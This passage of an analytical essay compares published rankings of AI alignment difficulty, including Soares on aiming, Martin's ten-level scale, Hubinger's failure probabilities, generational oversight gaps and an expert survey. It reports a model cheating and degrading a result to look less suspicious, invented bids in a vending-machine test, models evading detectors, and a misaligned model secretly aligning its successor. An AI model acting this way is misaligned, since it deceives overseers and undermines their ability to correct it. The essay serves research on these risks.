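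So Soares needs a separate reason to think that aiming is hard. He gives his best one in *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), which he offers as a clarification, not an argument. He expects the first minds people build to be a tangle of improvised parts, with no "goal slot" to put the right goal into, though some readers had thought he was assuming one. What these minds end up doing will depend on how they resolve their inner conflicts. Giving a mind like that a stable goal would take a mastery of cognition that people are very unlikely to gain just by finding out how to build one. A superintelligence would probably resolve those conflicts and settle on a goal, but by then it wouldn't let anyone change it.

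This defence doesn't depend on which problem people work on first. Making as many diamonds as possible is about as simple as a target can be, and Soares still thinks nobody knows how to build a mind that cleanly pursues it. He complains that people respond with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He thinks aiming an AI stays hard even when somebody supplies the target, while choosing a target becomes easy once people can aim. This is a fair comparison of conditional difficulty because it considers each problem with the other already solved.

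A published ranking may still be wrong if the goal doesn't have to be very exact. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith notes that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, yet may be reliable enough for real use, and suggests that AIs with alien motivations might be too. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, though he thinks relying on such AIs to refuse power would be extremely dangerous.

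Aiming may also include part of the work of choosing a target. Almost anything a powerful AI does will affect many things people care about, so it can't keep to a limited task without knowing which effects matter. Soares comes close to granting this when he discusses a test in which an AI must duplicate a strawberry and then do nothing else. He writes that an AI that passed would be either corrigible or very well aligned with "a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". If it were aligned with that notion, people would have specified something fairly subtle about human values and counted the work as aiming.

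Soares's order therefore holds for a very capable system that needs an exact and stable goal, provided indirect specification works. He admits that the details of indirect specification could still cause trouble.

### Martin's scale of possible worlds

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), by Sammy Martin, describes ten levels of difficulty instead of comparing the parts. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align powerful AI. At level 1, AI systems behave acceptably by default. At levels 2 and 3, careful human feedback or Constitutional AI is enough. Level 4 requires oversight that works on problems unaided people can't judge, level 5 adds AI help with research on oversight, and level 6 adds tools for reading a model's internal activity. At level 7, people have to experiment on dangerous systems that they can still contain. At level 8, systems change too suddenly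 for experiments to help, so people need a theory in advance. At level 9, people have to give up deep learning, and at level 10, alignment is impossible.

The levels are competing hypotheses about the world, and people can express their views by assigning a probability to each. Saying that level 7 is harder than level 3 is therefore a different kind of claim from saying that control is harder than goal specification.

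Martin also states conditions more carefully than most. The difficulty level depends on the system's architecture, the tasks it must do to reduce the danger from AI, and the feedback it gets. For example, Constitutional AI might be enough for a plain language model but fail for an equally capable agent built mainly by reinforcement learning. Other factors matter too, such as whether new technology favours attack or defence, but in the comments on *How difficult is AI Alignment?* Martin admits to "pretending that everything else is held fixed".

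The scale combines the difficulty of the tasks with the complexity of the feedback, though the two could vary separately. Another researcher suggested a separate axis for each. Martin declined, because people who expect to need complex feedback usually also expect to need difficult tasks. But people's opinions don't show that the two go together in fact. Someone who thinks better cyber defence would make the world safe, but would require reading a model's internal activity, ends up on the same level as someone who thinks the world needs self-replicating nanotechnology.

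Martin expects both progress and checking to take much more effort at higher levels. A reader objected that Constitutional AI is more complicated than ordinary human feedback but may not take much more human effort, because an AI does part of the work. Martin replied that the effort curve assumes no help from AI, and agreed that this is unrealistic. With such help, a higher level could take less human effort than a lower one. The scale therefore ranks worlds by how sophisticated a technique they need, and only loosely by effort.

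It also points to a dependence that rankings easily miss, where progress on one problem makes another harder. If the world is at level 7, better human feedback may mostly teach models to look aligned, which hides the remaining failures while making the models more capable. Suppose improving feedback saves 10 units of work if feedback is enough, which has a 70% chance, and adds 30 units if it isn't. On average the improvement adds 2 units of work, even though it will probably help.

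In 2024, Martin wrote that nobody had seen failures from level 4 or above outside deliberate demonstrations. Claude Mythos Preview has since come close to such a failure in one of Anthropic's tests, when it cheated and made the result less accurate so that it would look less suspicious.

### Hubinger on what remains hard

Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, also starts from a scale of possible worlds, drawn by Chris Olah, another Anthropic researcher. It runs from worlds where alignment is as hard as building a steam engine, through those where it is as hard as the Apollo programme, to those where it is as hard as solving P versus NP. Hubinger thinks current models are mostly well aligned, but that the evidence so far doesn't rule out alignment being as hard as Apollo.

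He divides the problem into outer and inner alignment, but uses the terms differently from the 2019 paper he co-wrote. Outer alignment is now the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, which makes it part of control. Inner alignment is now the problem of getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. A ranking of the two in the older senses therefore doesn't apply to the newer ones.

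Hubinger compares the versions of outer and inner alignment that developers have encountered with the versions he expects, but he doesn't rank the two problems against each other. Developers haven't encountered the hard version of outer alignment, because they can still read a transcript and understand what the model is doing. They have encountered inner alignment failures, but only ones that were easy to catch, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning plainly and misbehaved in scenarios that researchers had made up.

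The two hard versions also depend on each other. Hubinger says it is easy to ensure that a model generalizes well when people can directly verify how it is generalizing, so better oversight would make inner alignment easier, though it wouldn't solve it completely. He thinks people could be able to tell that a model is misaligned but have no good way to fix it, because training the model against the detector might only teach it to evade the detector. A model with reliably good motives would also need less oversight. Nobody can say which of the two is harder without an estimate of how large these effects are.

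Hubinger does rank three ways in which inner alignment could fail, using probabilities of catastrophe from a talk he gave in early 2024:

| Cause of the failure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pre-training alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10%, since lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona, a character the model learned to play in pre-training | 10–15% |
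| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world, such as running a company, produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% |

The order is clear, but it ranks the problems by probability, and we can infer little from it about how much work each one needs. It also depends on developers' choices, because long tasks are dangerous in this way only if developers train models heavily on them. Hubinger thought in 2025 that they had hardly begun to do so. If they never did, personas would rank first. Claude Opus 5's invented bids in the vending-machine simulation are the sort of conduct he worries about, but that was a test, and we can't tell from the score what kind of training was responsible.

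Personas could also become more dangerous as models become more capable. A weak model can't convincingly play a superintelligence, so training favours cruder characters, many of them from science fiction, whose misbehaviour is obvious. A stronger model could play its own idea of a real superintelligence, and if that character were misaligned, it would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

### Whether each model can align the next

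Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote the most detailed reply. Transformer reports that he left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment. He argues that an aligned model can help people align a slightly smarter one. The new model will be less capable than its supervisor for most of its training, he says, so developers can give it good values early. He compares this to mathematical induction, with Claude 3 Opus as the first case.

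As evidence that each step works, he cites the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people did better with an unreliable model's help. Other commenters doubted that this would last once models are better than people at everything. One of them had followed up on the study and found that participants were less likely to answer correctly if they exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions may just have led to longer conversations, but the finding gives little support to the idea that participants were supervising the model well.

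Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but worried that a misaligned model might secretly align its successor to itself. He also worried that the gap between each model and the next keeps widening because capability grows exponentially.

A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index asked Hubinger what units he was using, since both that index and chess-style ratings had risen roughly in a straight line. METR had found that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles at regular intervals, but even this is consistent with a constant gap between models one doubling apart. Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks half the time. It will complete a two-hour task made up of two of these a quarter of the time, while a model one doubling ahead will complete it half the time. The newer model's 50% success rate against the older model's 25% stays the same after every doubling,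 however long the tasks become. Hubinger replied that people can't always divide tasks like this, especially the task of overseeing a smarter system, and that revenue from AI was also growing exponentially.

The commenter seems right that exponential growth in one measure doesn't show that oversight is getting harder. In the games Engels and colleagues studied, the overseer's chance of success depended on the difference between the two ratings. But a gap that was constant in 2025 may have changed since. METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, so the gap will double unless new models also come out twice as often. People can therefore find out whether oversight gets harder with each generation if they measure both the gap and the overseers' skill.

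### Agreement, forecasts and a survey

Transformer reports some agreement among researchers that models learned human values more easily than people had feared, and that overseeing systems far beyond human ability is the hardest part still ahead. These claims assess goal specification and oversight at different levels of capability. Both problems are fairly manageable with today's models. With a superintelligence, oversight would surely be harder, but stating a goal that stays good under strong optimization might be harder too. Oversight may still be the harder of the two at that level, but success in teaching values to current models can't show that it is.

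Forecasts can be just as hard to compare. According to the same article, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt has written that the world could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7% with political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety. The two estimates are almost the same, but only Greenblatt's assumes a major effort on safety, so he evidently thinks the problem is much harder.

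In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike ranks aligning a superintelligence as harder than aligning an automated researcher as good as people, and this ranking needs fewer conditions to hold. If people aligned a superintelligence and knew they had succeeded, they would already have a trustworthy model at least as good as they are at alignment research, so aligning the researcher can't be the harder task. Whether it is "so much easier", as Leike believes, depends on how well people can check the researcher's work.

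*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) compares how fast alignment and capability are advancing. Models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, and its owners respond by giving it bigger decisions, which raises the average cost of a failure from $1,000 to $10,000. The expected loss per decision rises from $20 to $100, although the agent is better aligned. If they had kept the decisions small, it would have fallen to $10. So whether alignment has improved enough to match the stakes depends on how much people entrust to AI. The measures may also overstate how aligned the models are, because developers correct the failures they can see.

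In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of safety research from a list of 105. One question was how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers call this tractability, and it is close to what a funder wants to know.

The answers don't give a single order for goals and control, because the order depends on what counts as control. Five areas concerned with values, such as managing conflicts between them, average 3.85. Monitoring AI agents and controlling untrusted models average 4.24, so control looks more tractable than goals if it means this kind of work. It looks less tractable if it means scalable oversight, where four approaches, including debate, average 3.28. Access control and preventing models from copying themselves out of a company's systems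 score lower still, at 2.75 each. They may not be conceptually difficult, though, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest that security engineering of this sort needs larger programmes over more years.

The samples are also tiny. Only four people rated each of the five areas concerned with values, so changing one person's rating by one point would change an area's average by 0.25. Specialists rated only the fields they knew, so a difference between two areas' ratings may reflect a difference between the groups who rated them. The questions didn't specify a level of AI capability, and the specialists answered them between late December 2024 and early March 2025.

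### The rankings compared

| Ranking | Capability level | What it takes as solved or fixed | What would reverse it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares: aiming an AI is harder than choosing its target | Able to threaten the whole world | For each problem, the other one; indirect specification works | A rough aim is safe enough, or indirect specification fails | Holds under these conditions, but the percentages have no fixed meaning |
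| Martin: worlds that need more advanced techniques are harder | Able to do tasks that greatly reduce the danger from AI | Architecture, tasks and feedback; no help from AI | Help from AI, if harder means more human work | Holds for the technique needed; doesn't rank the parts |
| Hubinger: outer and inner alignment both have hard versions ahead | Smarter than people | Neither | He gives no order to reverse | No determinate answer about which is harder |
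| Hubinger: long tasks are the likeliest cause of an inner catastrophe, then personas, then pre-training | Future models | Developers train heavily on long tasks | Developers avoid such training | Holds under this condition, as one researcher's forecast |
| *Alignment is not solved*: a superintelligence is harder to align than a human-level researcher | Both levels stated | Nothing for the order; people can check the researcher's work for "so much easier" | Nothing, if people would know that they had aligned the superintelligence | Survives |
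| Transformer: oversight is harder than conveying values | Superhuman for oversight, today's for values | Not stated | Stating a goal for a superintelligence proves harder than overseeing it | No determinate answer until both are judged at one level |
| *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*: alignment is improving too slowly for the stakes | Models of early 2026 | People keep entrusting more to AI | People limit what a failure can cost | Holds under this condition |
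| O'Brien and colleagues: scores for goals and control | Not stated | Not stated | Counting different areas as control | No determinate answer |
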